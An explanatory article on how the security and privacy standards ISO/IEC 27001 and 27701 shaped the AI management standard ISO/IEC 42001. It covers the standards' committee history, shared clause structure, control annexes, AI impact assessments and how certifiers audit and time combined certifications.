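# How ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701 shaped the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and how organizations are certified to them together

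## What are ISO/IEC 27001, 27701 and 42001, and who wrote them?

ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27701 and ISO/IEC 42001 are international standards for how an organization manages information security, personal data and artificial intelligence (AI), respectively. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish them jointly. Their members are national bodies, which send experts to committees and vote on drafts. All three are management system standards, which set requirements for an organization rather than a product. They cover how the organization makes policy, assigns duties, handles risk, checks itself and improves.

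A product standard for electric kettles might limit how hot the handle can get, and a laboratory can test a kettle against that limit. A management system standard, such as ISO 9001 for quality, applies to the company that makes the kettle. The company has to set quality goals, put someone in charge, train its staff, record faults and deal with their causes. An auditor can check all of this without testing a kettle. A company that does it well can still make a bad kettle, though ideally it does so less often and finds out sooner. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organization behind a chatbot, and meeting the standard does not guarantee that the chatbot's answers are accurate.

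ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the AI standard, defines a management system as a "set of interrelated or interacting elements of an ..." used to establish policies, objectives, and processes for reaching those objectives. The definition is abstract because it has to fit any subject. Dansk Standard's *What is a management system* more plainly describes a good system for a small firm as mostly a clear set of operations and a clear role for each employee.

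ISO's page *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* divides management system standards (MSS) into Type A, which contains requirements, and Type B, which contains only guidance. An organization can claim to conform only to a Type A standard, so only Type A can lead to a certificate. ISO/IEC 27001, 27701 and 42001 are all Type A.

### The two committees

ISO and IEC have a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1, which splits its work among subcommittees. SC 27, the subcommittee for information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection, wrote ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701. It produces technical standards as well as management standards, according to its *Business Plan for JTC 1/SC 27* for 2019–2020.

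SC 42, the much younger subcommittee for AI, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. IEC (2017) circulated the request to create the subcommittee in October 2017. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2020) reports that ISO's Technical Management Board, which oversees the committees, commented on the plan. The new subcommittee responded at its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, by resolving to include societal concerns in its programme of work. ISO and IEC completed its establishment the following month.

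ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists two tasks for the committee, which are to serve as the focus for JTC 1's standards on AI and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021) shows that by September 2021 the committee had 33 participating countries, 17 observers and 24 active projects, on subjects ranging from terminology to the robustness of neural networks. The management system standard was one of these projects.

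### The standards by date

SC 27 published the first edition of ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. The second edition, in 2013, moved the requirements into a clause order that ISO had devised for all its management system standards, and the third followed in 2022. An organization that meets the requirements runs an information security management system, or ISMS, which protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information.

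The privacy standard, ISO/IEC 27701, came next. The encyclopedia article *ISO/IEC 27701* traces it to an initiative by French experts and a proposal from SC 27's privacy working group in April 2016. The first edition appeared in August 2019 as an extension to ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion guide, ISO/IEC 27002 (ISO/IEC, 2019). It specifies a privacy information management system (PIMS) for organizations that decide how to process personal data or process it for others. SC 27 replaced it with a second edition in October 2025, released on the 14th according to DNV's *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released* (2025). The foreword lists one main change, which is that the document is now a stand-alone management system standard (ISO/IEC, 2025). An organization therefore no longer needs a certified ISMS first (Davies, *ISO updates standard on managing privacy compliance programs*).

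ISO/IEC 42001 came out on 18 December 2023. It specifies an AI management system, or AIMS, for organizations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for those who certify organizations to ISO/IEC 42001, followed in July 2025, so certifiers had no published AI-specific standard for their own work for about 19 months. Slovenia's standards body, SIST, published ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in May 2026, according to its catalogue entry *Information technology* (2026).

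ISO/IEC 27001, 27701 and 42001 all end in 01 because of ISO's numbering practice for Type A management system standards. The Technical Management Board made this practice official on 5 April 2019, partly to protect the "brand value" of Type A standards. Its Resolution 39/2019 requires every new Type A standard to have a number ending in 01 and bars new Type B standards from using one (ISO, *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2019*, 2019). SC 27 was then finishing its privacy standard under the number 27552. The catalogue entry confirms the earlier number (ISO/IEC, 2019), and the encyclopedia article attributes the switch to 27701 to the resolution. The AI standard was first numbered 5394, and the same rule presumably explains its change. ISO/IEC 42006 can end in 06 because it sets requirements for certifiers and is not a management system standard.

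### The harmonized structure

Before 2012, each committee laid out its management system standard in its own way. The requirements for internal audits, for example, were in clause 6 of the security standard, ISO/IEC 27001:2005, and in clause 8.2.2 of the quality standard, ISO 9001:2008. Both moved to clause 9.2 in the editions that followed, because ISO had added a common template to its procedural rules, in a part long known as *Annex SL*, and required committees to build their standards on it. The template, first called the high level structure and now the harmonized structure, fixes the clause numbers and titles, the core text and the basic definitions. ISO's stated reason is that a shared structure helps organizations that want to run a single system that meets two or more standards.

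The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and are based on an older management idea, the plan-do-check-act cycle. As Brand Compliance's *What is a management system?* describes it, an organization plans how to reach its objectives, carries out the plans, checks the results and acts on what it found, then starts again. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, finds the same clauses and cycle in the AI, security and quality standards. The last column below shows one common way of matching clauses to stages.

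| Clause | What the organization must do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context of the organization | Work out its circumstances, whose expectations matter and what the system covers | Plan |
| 5 Leadership | Have top management adopt a policy and assign responsibilities | Plan |
| 6 Planning | Assess risks and opportunities, set objectives, plan changes | Plan |
| 7 Support | Provide resources, skills, awareness, communication and documents | Do |
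| 8 Operation | Run the planned processes and keep them under control | Do |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and put the findings before top management | Check |
| 10 Improvement | Correct failures, remove their causes and keep improving | Act |

Suppose a company uses software to rank job applications. Under clause 6, it identifies the risk that the software ranks women lower and decides on a monthly test. Under clause 8, it runs the test. An internal audit under clause 9 finds that nobody ran it in March because the one employee who knew how was on leave. Under clause 10, the company then has to remove the cause as well as run the missed test, perhaps by training a second person.

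Committees add their own subject matter to the common text. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 opens with the general duty to determine the external and internal issues that affect the management system, with "AI" inserted where another standard would name its own subject. The clause then requires the organization to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. ISO has been adding this requirement across its management system standards, and also lists climate amendments to those on workplace safety and records management. After the climate requirement, SC 42 added one specific to AI, which is that the organization must consider the intended purpose of its AI systems and determine its role towards them, for example as developer, provider or user.

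The harmonized structure is not quite universal. ISO's list classes the quality standard for medical devices as Type A but does not mark it as using the structure. ISO/IEC 27701 is also unmarked, but the list may just be out of date, since the 2025 edition applies ISO's common framework and has the same main headings in clauses 4 to 10.

### Who checks whom

ISO and IEC write standards but do not certify anyone. An organization that wants to show it conforms to a standard needs evidence, usually from an audit. ISO distinguishes three kinds of audit. In a first-party audit, the organization audits itself. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organization audits it, typically a customer checking a supplier. An independent firm carries out a third-party audit, which can lead to a certificate.

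That independent firm is called the certification body, and DNV and Bureau Veritas are two large ones. The certification body examines the organization's documents and practice, decides whether they meet the standard and issues the certificate, which typically lasts three years with a surveillance audit each year, according to Dhiman. Because the client pays the certification body, there is a worry about how strict it will be.

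An accreditation body, usually a national one such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, examines certification bodies and approves them for particular standards. It assesses them against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general rules for bodies that audit and certify management systems of any kind. These rules cover the certifier's impartiality, the competence of its auditors and the conduct of the audit.

Some subjects have rules that supplement the general ones. For AI, these are in ISO/IEC 42006, which is meant for both certification bodies and the accreditation bodies that assess them (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC (2024) explained the reasoning more fully in the draft, which aimed to let accreditation bodies assess certification bodies' competence uniformly and to make certificates from different certification bodies comparable.

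A customer who relies on an AI management certificate is trusting the organization's own account of its work, the certifier's audit of that account and the accreditation body's supervision of the certifier. But a firm without accreditation can also audit a client and issue a certificate, so a customer who wants that supervision has to look for the accreditation body's mark.

### How SC 42 came to write ISO/IEC 42001

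Certification was part of the plan from early on. SC 42 took up the idea of a management system standard at its fourth plenary meeting, in Tokyo in October 2019. It set up an advisory group under Jim MacFie of Canada to prepare a justification study, which JTC 1's rules require for a new standard of this type. The group had to identify the elements of an AI management system standard, show that one was viable and report back in April 2020. SC 42 listed the group's work as complete in September 2020. The study does not appear to be public.

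The British standards body, BSI, posted the proposal's text for comment as *ISO/IEC NP 5394 Information Technology*. The page is undated but must precede the project's approval in August 2020. The proposers wanted organizations to be able to show that they had processes specific to AI, for instance for finding and treating bias in training data. They listed discrimination among their concerns and gave the example of an advertising system that does not show some job advertisements to women. They argued that consumers could rely on certification as a reason to trust AI products, and that governments could use third-party certification to regulate many sectors at once, with more flexibility than prescriptive rules for each sector would allow. They offered no evidence for these hopes. They meant the standard to work either alone or alongside existing management system standards.

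ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 finished approving the project on 26 August 2020 and gave it to its working group on foundational standards. The committee named Marta Janczarski as project editor and Paul Cotton as head of the working group. Like MacFie, both represented Canada. A year later the text was moving to the committee draft stage, when national bodies comment formally. The catalogue gives a due date of 26 August 2023, so the standard was published a little under four months late.

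The scope barely changed between the proposal and the published standard. The proposers wanted to help organizations "develop or use" AI responsibly and meet "applicable regulatory requirements". In the published standard, these phrases became "develop, provide or use" and "applicable requirements".

SC 27's part is harder to establish. SC 42 had two liaison officers to SC 27, Peter Deussen of Germany and Sun Yan of China, and by 2021 SC 27 was also listed as having a liaison to SC 42, though without a named officer. The clearest exchange in the business plans dates from late 2019, when SC 42 formed a small group under Deussen to comment on drafts from SC 27's privacy working group. The two committees were certainly in contact, but the public record does not show that security or privacy experts from SC 27 drafted any of ISO/IEC 42001. The working drafts and national comments on ISO/IEC 42001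 are not public, so evidence of what the standard inherited has to come from the published texts.

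## What did ISO/IEC 42001 take from the security and privacy standards, and what is new?

The best evidence here that SC 27 influenced ISO/IEC 42001 is two features it shares with ISO/IEC 27001 that are not part of the harmonized structure for ISO management system standards. The first is a reference list of controls, called Annex A. A control is a measure that changes a risk, such as an access rule or a data-quality check. The second is a required statement of applicability (SoA), in which the organization lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental management have neither feature. The seven requirement clauses that ISO/IEC 42001 shares with ISO/IEC 27001 are weak evidence, because nearly all recent ISO management system standards have them. Advisera's *ISO 42001 vs. ISO 27001*, a consultancy's comparison, lists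 the SoA as a similarity between these two standards, and separately lists internal audits and management reviews as features that other management standards also have.

The subclause numbering also matches. Both standards cover risk assessment in clause 6.1.2 and risk treatment in 6.1.3, and clauses 8.2 and 8.3 require the organization to carry them out. Some controls are worded almost identically apart from their subject, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2023), an identical national edition of ISO/IEC 27001:2022, requires security roles to be "defined and allocated according to the organization needs". Control A.3.2 of the AI standard requires AI roles to be "defined and allocated according to the needs of the organization".

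### The inherited method

In both standards, clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 take an organization through six steps.

1. It assesses its risks. It decides what level of risk is acceptable, identifies risks, estimates how serious and how likely each one is, and ranks them.
2. It chooses a treatment for each risk, such as reducing it, passing it to someone else or accepting it.
3. It determines the controls it needs for those treatments, which it can design itself or take from any source.
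4. It compares these controls with Annex A, to make sure it has not overlooked a necessary one.
5. It writes the SoA.
6. It draws up a risk treatment plan, and the people responsible approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has published an example of the second step from StackAware, a company that uses OpenAI's models. StackAware accepted one risk it considered marginal. It transferred part of the risk of copyright litigation by relying on OpenAI's promise to indemnify customers. To reduce the risk of leaking sensitive information, it told staff to opt out of letting vendors train models on their data wherever possible. It also applied every control in Annex A, although the standard does not require organizations to apply them all.

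Annex A comes late in this sequence because the organization uses it to check the controls it has already chosen, although guides often present it as a menu. Both the AI and security standards allow an organization to exclude controls in Annex A if it gives reasons. *ISO 42001* (Gierl, 2026), an article from the audit firm Schellman, describes the AI list this way but mistakenly contrasts it with the security list. Both annexes are labelled "normative", which normally marks binding text, but the binding requirement is to compare the chosen controls with the annex and justify the choices.

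SC 42 did make changes to clause 6.1.3:

| Subject | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex A | Compare the chosen controls with it | The same, then consider its relevant controls and whether others are necessary |
| Guidance | No requirement | Consider the guidance in Annex B |
| Content of the SoA | Necessary controls, reasons for including them, whether they are in place, reasons for excluding any from Annex A | Necessary controls, reasons for inclusion and exclusion |
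| Approval | Risk owners | "Designated management" |
| Sharing the controls | No requirement in this clause | Communicate them internally and make them available to interested parties, as appropriate |

An AI SoA therefore does not have to show whether a control is already working, though clause 8.1 requires the organization to implement and monitor its controls. The AI standard also drops the requirement to name an owner for each risk. But a note to its definition of the SoA requires the document to reflect all identified risks as well as the controls, so a list of controls alone would not be enough.

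The bigger change is what counts as a risk. ISO/IEC 27001 limits the risk assessment to loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. ISO/IEC 42001 covers anything that could help or hinder the organization's AI objectives, and requires the organization to assess consequences for itself, individuals and societies.

### The two lists of controls

ISO/IEC 27001:2022 has 93 controls in four themes: 37 organizational, 8 on people, 14 physical and 34 technological. ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls under nine headings. Each heading has one objective, except the life cycle, which has two.

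Secondary sources disagree on the number of controls in ISO/IEC 42001. Dhiman and Gierl both give 38, which matches a count of the standard's own table, while Bastion gives 39. Gierl's breakdown by heading adds up to only 27. Gierl also places human oversight at A.8.4, but that control covers communicating incidents. None of the 38 controls mentions human oversight, which appears only in the guidance in Annex B.

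The last column below gives the nearest security controls by subject.

| Heading in ISO/IEC 42001 | Controls | Example | Nearest in ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Document an AI policy | 5.1 |
| A.3 Internal organization | 2 | Set up a way to report concerns | 5.2, 6.8 |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document data, tools, computing and people | 5.9 |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups | None |
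| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Define tests and criteria for using them | 8.15, 8.25, 8.29 |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Record where data came from | None close |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Let outsiders report harm | 5.24 to 5.26, in part |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Keep to the system's intended use | 5.10 |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities with suppliers | 5.19 to 5.22 |

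Controls on the same subject can have different purposes. Security testing under control 8.29 of ISO/IEC 27001 is meant to find weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Under A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001, a company also has to define how it will check that its AI system works, and the guidance suggests setting acceptable error rates and evaluating risks to the people affected. The data controls in ISO/IEC 42001 differ more from the security controls. They require an organization to set quality requirements for its data and to document how it acquired, selected and prepared the data. Access controls can keep a database secure, but a model trained on it can still be bad if the data are unrepresentative.

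The AI list has nothing on locks, passwords or malware. Even attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), appear only in later annexes. The AI standard refers organizations to ISO/IEC 27001 for thorough security management. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, argues that the ISO standards do not clearly define the boundary between the security and AI management systems, and proposes four AI modules for Germany's national security framework to fill the gap.

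### Annexes B, C and D

ISO/IEC 27001 has only one annex, Annex A, which lists controls that SC 27 derived from a separate guide, ISO/IEC 27002. Organizations need that guide for advice on implementing the controls. SC 42 put the equivalent guidance inside ISO/IEC 42001 itself, where Annex B explains how to implement each of the 38 controls and fills about half of the document. Organizations have to consider this guidance, but they do not have to justify in the SoA which parts they follow.

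Annexes C and D are informative. Annex C lists 11 possible objectives and seven sources of risk, such as a high level of automation or immature technology. Security and privacy are two of the objectives, and others include fairness, safety and environmental impact. Annex D covers using the standard in different sectors and with other management standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701. Advisera considers Annex D too general to be very useful.

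### The AI system impact assessment

The main addition to the inherited method is clause 6.1.4, which requires an AI system impact assessment. In this formal, documented process, an organization identifies, evaluates and addresses the effects an AI system can have on individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of the technical and social setting. The organization repeats it at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes, and must consider the results in its risk assessment.

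Annex B suggests what to look for. For individuals, this includes effects on their legal position, life opportunities, well-being and human rights, with attention to groups such as children, elderly people and workers. For societies, the examples include access to loans, election misinformation and greenhouse gas emissions. In May 2025, ISO/IEC published a separate guide to these assessments, ISO/IEC 42005. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, its scope includes when to do an assessment, how to document it and how to fit it into risk management.

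As Advisera notes, the impact assessment covers only effects outside the company, while the risk assessment also covers risks to the company itself. The standard does not limit the impact assessment to very likely outcomes, and the guidance includes analysing likelihood. Advisera is therefore wrong to say that the assessment deals with very likely outcomes. Clause 6.1.4 also sets no minimum level of potential impact, although Dhiman describes the assessment as required where that impact is high. However, Annex B lets an organization define the circumstances that call for an assessment, such as a critical purpose or sensitive data.

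ISO/IEC 27701 had already extended the security method to the people whom personal data describe, so concern for outsiders was not entirely new in ISO/IEC 42001. iTeh Standards' *Privacy Information Management System per ISO/IEC 27701*, a summary of a European supplement to the 2019 edition, describes a duty to assess controls for privacy risks to those people as well as for information security. The 2025 edition has 31 controls for organizations that decide how to use personal data, according to *What are the PII controller controls in ISO 27701:2025?* by ISMS.online, a compliance software vendor. Ten are duties to the people the data describe, on matters such as transparency and automated decisions, and another covers privacy impact assessments.

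ISO/IEC 42001 covers more people, including those who have no personal data in the AI system. For example, an organization has to consider voters misled by a fake video that its system made. The AI assessment is also more firmly required. Four controls in Annex A deal with it, but an organization that justified excluding them would still have to meet clause 6.1.4.

### Roles

Clause 4.1 requires an organization to determine its roles, for which ISO/IEC lists six groups: providers, producers (including developers and testers), customers (including users), partners such as data suppliers, the subjects of AI systems, and authorities. An organization can have several roles, and these can affect which controls apply and to what extent. According to Gierl, a provider's risk assessment focuses on the system itself, such as bias in its training data, while a user's focuses on how it uses the system,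 such as whether staff rely too much on the output.

ISO/IEC 27001 has no such duty, but since 2019 ISO/IEC 27701 has required an organization to determine whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. *ISO 27701 Annex A Controls Analysis*, a table from the certifier NQA, shows that the 2019 edition extended clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 27001. SC 42 also put its rule on roles in clause 4.1 of the AI standard, where a note mentions controllers and processors as an influence on an organization's role. This is probably the clearest borrowing from the privacy standard, although the AI roles come from SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989.

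ISMS.online explains that ISO/IEC 27701 has separate controls for controllers and processors, and that an organization determines its role for each instance of processing. ISO/IEC 42001 instead has a single list of controls for all organizations, so each organization has to work out what its role means for each control.

### The privacy standard's redesign

ISO/IEC 42001 could be used on its own from the start, whereas ISO/IEC 27701 depended on ISO/IEC 27001 until its 2025 edition. The contents list in BSI's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) shows that this edition has its own controls in Annex A and guidance in Annex B.

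The control counts for the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 27701 come from secondary sources. ISMS.online's *How is Annex A structured in ISO 27701:2025?* lists 31 for controllers, 18 for processors and 29 on security for both, a total of 78. An unsigned web summary, *ISO/IEC 27701:2025*, gives approximate figures of 34, 21 and 29. The total of 78 looks more reliable because ISMS.online reports that the privacy controls did not change, and its eight controls on collecting and processing data match the eight in NQA's table for 2019. According to ISMS.online's *What are the shared security controls in ISO 27701:2025?*, the 29 security controls replaced more than 90 subclauses, and SC 27 kept only those that needed guidance specific to personal data.

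The redrafted ISO/IEC 27701 resembles ISO/IEC 42001, which came out almost two years earlier, but no public evidence shows that the AI standard influenced it. Its foreword gives no reason for the redrafting. BSI (2025) presented the new edition as more accessible and practical, and pointed to its use by organizations without a security certificate. The contents list has no counterpart to clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001, and the edition has no controls specific to AI, according to ISMS.online's *How does ISO 27701:2025 apply to AI systems that process personal data?*. Its separate controls for controllers and processors predate the AI standard.

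UKAS's *Transition Requirements* (2026) allows accredited bodies two years from publication to adapt to the change, and ISMS.online gives October 2028 as the deadline for organizations certified to the old edition.

### One system under both standards

Suppose the company that ranks job applications with software trained the model on its own past hiring decisions. For ISO/IEC 27001, the company looks at what could happen to the information. It finds that any employee can open applicants' files and scores, so it lets only recruiters open them.

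For ISO/IEC 42001, it also does an impact assessment. The model affects applicants' life opportunities, and because most past hires were men, it may rank women lower. The company takes this finding into its risk assessment and decides to compare the rankings of men and women every month. Its two SoAs could then contain these rows:

| Standard | Control | Included? | Justification | In place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
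| ISO/IEC 27001 | 8.3 Information access restriction | Yes | Employees outside recruitment could read applicants' files and scores | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A.6.2.6 AI system operation and monitoring | Yes | The model may rank women lower because it learned from past hires, who were mostly men | Yes (optional entry) |

Neither control can replace the other. The model could keep giving women unfairly low scores even if the access rule worked perfectly, and the monthly comparison would not stop an employee from reading a colleague's application.

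If the company had bought the model instead, it would be an AI customer rather than an AI producer. It could probably justify excluding the control on preparing data (A.7.6), and would depend more on the one on suppliers (A.10.3). Under the privacy standard, it would be a controller either way, because it decides why it processes the applicants' data.

### Whose risk counts?

One objection to reusing this method is that SC 27 designed it to protect an organization's information, and it is poorly suited to managing harm to outsiders. The organization decides what risk is acceptable, chooses the controls and accepts whatever risk remains. That makes sense when the organization bears most of the loss, for example when criminals lock its files and demand a ransom. But when the hiring model rejects a qualified woman, she bears most of the loss and has no say in whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

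SC 42 added the impact assessment, which Annex B justifies by the significant effects that AI systems can have on people and societies. The risk assessment must cover those effects too, so a company that considered only its own legal bills and reputation would not meet the standard.

This answers the objection about whose harm the company examines, but not the one about who decides. The company must consider the results of the impact assessment, but the standard does not specify what it must do about them, and the company can choose whether to show them to outsiders. The guidance recommends consulting experts and users where necessary, but the users of a hiring model are recruiters rather than applicants. The guidance also mentions engaging interested parties during development, which could include applicants. Control A.8.3 gives outsiders a way to report harm, though usually after it has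 happened.

Dhiman notes that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. Suppose the monthly comparison shows that the model ranks women lower, and management accepts the gap. The AI policy must commit the company to meeting applicable requirements, so accepting the gap would break that commitment if the law forbids it. If neither law nor contract forbids the gap, management can largely decide whether to accept it.

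## How does an organization with a security certificate add the AI one, and how is it audited for both?

An organization with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can extend its information security management system to meet ISO/IEC 42001, because it already meets most of the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. The remaining work concerns effects on people outside the organization, which a security audit does not cover.

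### Extending the system

The organization first decides what its AIMS covers and what role the organization has towards each AI system. The AIMS and the ISMS can differ in scope. Suppose the company that ranks job applications has 60 people in its ISMS because they all handle confidential information. Its AIMS could cover only the 20 who build, run, oversee or use the ranking model.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces this requirement. If the model runs on servers that another organization shares or manages, the AI risk assessment must also cover that connection.

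Next, the company lists its AI systems, including those it bought. The inventory it keeps for ISO/IEC 27001 is a good start, but it might describe the ranking software as an ordinary application. For AI, the company also needs to know what each system is for, who supplied it, what data it uses and whom it affects.

Then it can sort its existing procedures. Tamura (2025), in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, writes for the certification body Schellman and names risk management, internal audit and continual improvement as parts that carry over. Sigman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, also for Schellman, adds incident response and performance monitoring. The company in the example might divide the work like this:

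| Existing procedure | What can stay | What the company adds |
|---|---|---|
| Document control | Approval, version numbers, storage | AI policy, impact assessments, records about data |
| Internal audit | Schedule and method | The AI requirements, and an auditor who understands them |
| Management review | The meeting and most of its agenda | AI objectives, results and complaints |
| Corrective action | The log and the search for causes | Failures that harm applicants, even if no information leaks |
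| Supplier checks | Contracts and security questions | How the supplier tested the model, and who is responsible for what |

The company can use the same procedure for both internal audits, but it still has to audit the AIMS, because last year's security audit did not cover the ranking model. Sigman lists completing this audit and dealing with the problems it found among the signs that an organization is ready for certification.

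Three things are mostly new: the criteria for AI risk, the impact assessment, and the SoA for the AI controls. The company's security scale might rate a loss by records leaked or hours of downtime, which doesn't help rate the harm to a qualified applicant whom the model rejects. Tamura describes the impact assessment as a precursor to risk management because its results help determine the controls.

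The company could put both SoAs in one file, but separate documents are probably simpler. According to ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the AI certificate must state which version of the SoA it is based on. If both SoAs shared a version number, a change to a rule about door locks would make the version on the AI certificate out of date.

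### Where teams go wrong

The audit firm Sensiba lists several mistakes organizations make when setting the scope and counting the people in it. Some leave out support teams, such as IT or legal staff, or underestimate the part that vendors and consultants play. Others count people who have no effect on the AIMS, or include every AI function without setting priorities. Sensiba also warns against neglecting records of how an organization acquired its data and where the data came from. Security teams may be especially likely to neglect these records, since ISO/IEC 27001 has no close equivalent to the AI standard's data controls.

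Tamura's main warning to organizations with an ISMS is to look beyond traditional security risks to ethical, legal and social ones, which fits the differences between the two standards. However, both firms sell audits, and neither reports how many clients made each mistake, so their advice is better evidence of what auditors look for than of how common the mistakes are.

### The audit, from stage 1 to recertification

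The initial audit has two stages, as it does for ISO/IEC 27001. In stage 1, the certification body examines the design of the AIMS, including its scope, policies, methods for assessing risks and impacts, and SoA. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to understand the client's "information security policy and objectives". This is slightly odd for an AI audit, and SC 42 probably carried it over from SC 27's rules for security audits. A client with an ISMS will already have these documents.

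ISO/IEC 42006 requires a written report on stage 1, although ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not require a full one. The certification body reviews the report before it decides whether to proceed to stage 2. According to Tamura, stage 1 usually takes one or two days, and stage 2 usually follows 4 to 12 weeks later. If the gap exceeds six months, the client may have to repeat stage 1.

The gap between stage 1 and stage 2 of the audit gives the company time to fix problems. An auditor might notice in stage 1 that the company's impact assessment considers recruiters but not applicants. If the company has not corrected this by stage 2, the auditor can record it as a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement.

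Stage 2 tests whether the client does what its documents describe. Auditors interview staff, watch processes and sample records. They might ask for the monthly comparisons of how the model ranks men and women, find that March is missing, and check whether the client dealt with the cause. According to Tamura, stage 2 takes three to nine days or more.

An organization can be certified with minor nonconformities if the certification body accepts its plan for correcting them, according to NABCB's text of ISO/IEC 17021-1. The certification body must verify that any major nonconformities have been corrected. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage before recommending certification. The people who did the audit cannot make the final certification decision.

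The certificate lasts three years. Surveillance audits take place yearly, the first within 12 months of the certification decision. They always cover internal audits, management review, complaints and changes, but only a sample of the rest. The recertification audit covers every requirement again. ISO/IEC 17021-1 puts it in the third year, before the certificate expires, although Sigman places it in year 4.

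An organization that adds the AI certificate later will usually have two certification cycles with different dates. Sigman recommends aligning them so that one audit visit can cover both. The organization could time its first AI audit to coincide with its security recertification. If it does not want to wait that long, it could add the AI audit to a security surveillance visit and later bring the AI recertification forward to align the cycles.

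### Combining documents and audits

ISO/IEC 42006 sets separate conditions for combining documents and for combining audits. Clause 9.1.6.2 says the certification body may accept documents that also cover security, privacy, risk management or quality, "as long as the AIMS can be clearly identified", along with its interfaces to the other systems. For example, a single risk register would be acceptable if it showed which entries are AI risks and which AIMS controls are run under the ISMS.

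Clause 9.1.6.3 allows an AIMS audit to be combined with audits of other management systems. The certification body must be able to show that the audit meets all the requirements for AIMS certification. The audit report must make all the elements important to the AIMS easy to identify, and combining the audits must not reduce their quality. The clause gives no way to measure quality, so the rules on audit time are the more concrete safeguard.

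The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which set common rules for accreditation bodies and the certification bodies they approve, adds further conditions. Its *Application of ISO/IEC 17021 for Audits of Integrated Management Systems* (2023), known as MD 11, allows one report for both standards if a reader can trace each finding to the standard it concerns. The certification body also has to consider whether a failure under one standard affects compliance with the other. For example, if former employees can still log in to the company's systems, that is a security failure, and it is also an AI problem if they can change the model's training data. If the certification body suspends one certificate, it has to investigate how this affects the other.

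### How certifiers set the audit time

Audit time depends first on the number of people. For an ISMS, the certification body generally counts everyone who works under the organization's control within the scope, wherever they are. For an AIMS, ISO's 2025 draft of the certifier rules refers to people "involved in the AI life cycle processes". Sensiba includes in this group data scientists, product managers, risk and compliance staff, and the IT and cybersecurity teams that support the AIMS. It converts part-time work to full-time equivalents, so two engineers who each spend half their time on AI count as one person.

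The second factor is the client's role. Sensiba reproduces these baseline figures, in audit days, from ISO/IEC 42006:

| People | Producer | Developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

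A producer here is responsible for the full life cycle, from design to deployment, so the table can treat a developer separately. The figures come only from this secondary source. Tamura's estimates for the two stages total 4 to 11 days or more, which is consistent with the table but too broad to confirm any row.

The security standard provides a better check. *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, for multisite (C.6)* (2024), an answer from European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, discusses a company with three sites of 50 people each. Under ISO/IEC 27006-1, SC 27's rules for those who certify an ISMS, an audit takes 10 days for 50 people and 13 days for 150, the same figures as in the producer column.

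This looks like direct influence from the security template, although two matching points do not prove that the whole column is the same. The other columns also suggest that SC 42 started from the producer figures, because the figure for several roles is always 30 to 36% higher than the producer's, and the figure for a developer, provider or user is 29 to 36% lower. Like ISO/IEC 27006-1 (ISO, 2024), ISO/IEC 42006 also has its audit-time rules in a binding annex and its calculation methods in an informative one.

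The certification body then adjusts the baseline. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it to consider the client's complexity, technology, regulation, outsourcing, number of sites, risks and earlier audit results. For security audits, Schellman's *6 Factors That Can Affect Your ISO 27001 Timeline* (2022) lists language barriers and multiple buildings as reasons for more time, and a mature system and an auditor who already knows the organization as reasons for less. The auditor's familiarity could favour keeping the same certification body for both certificates.

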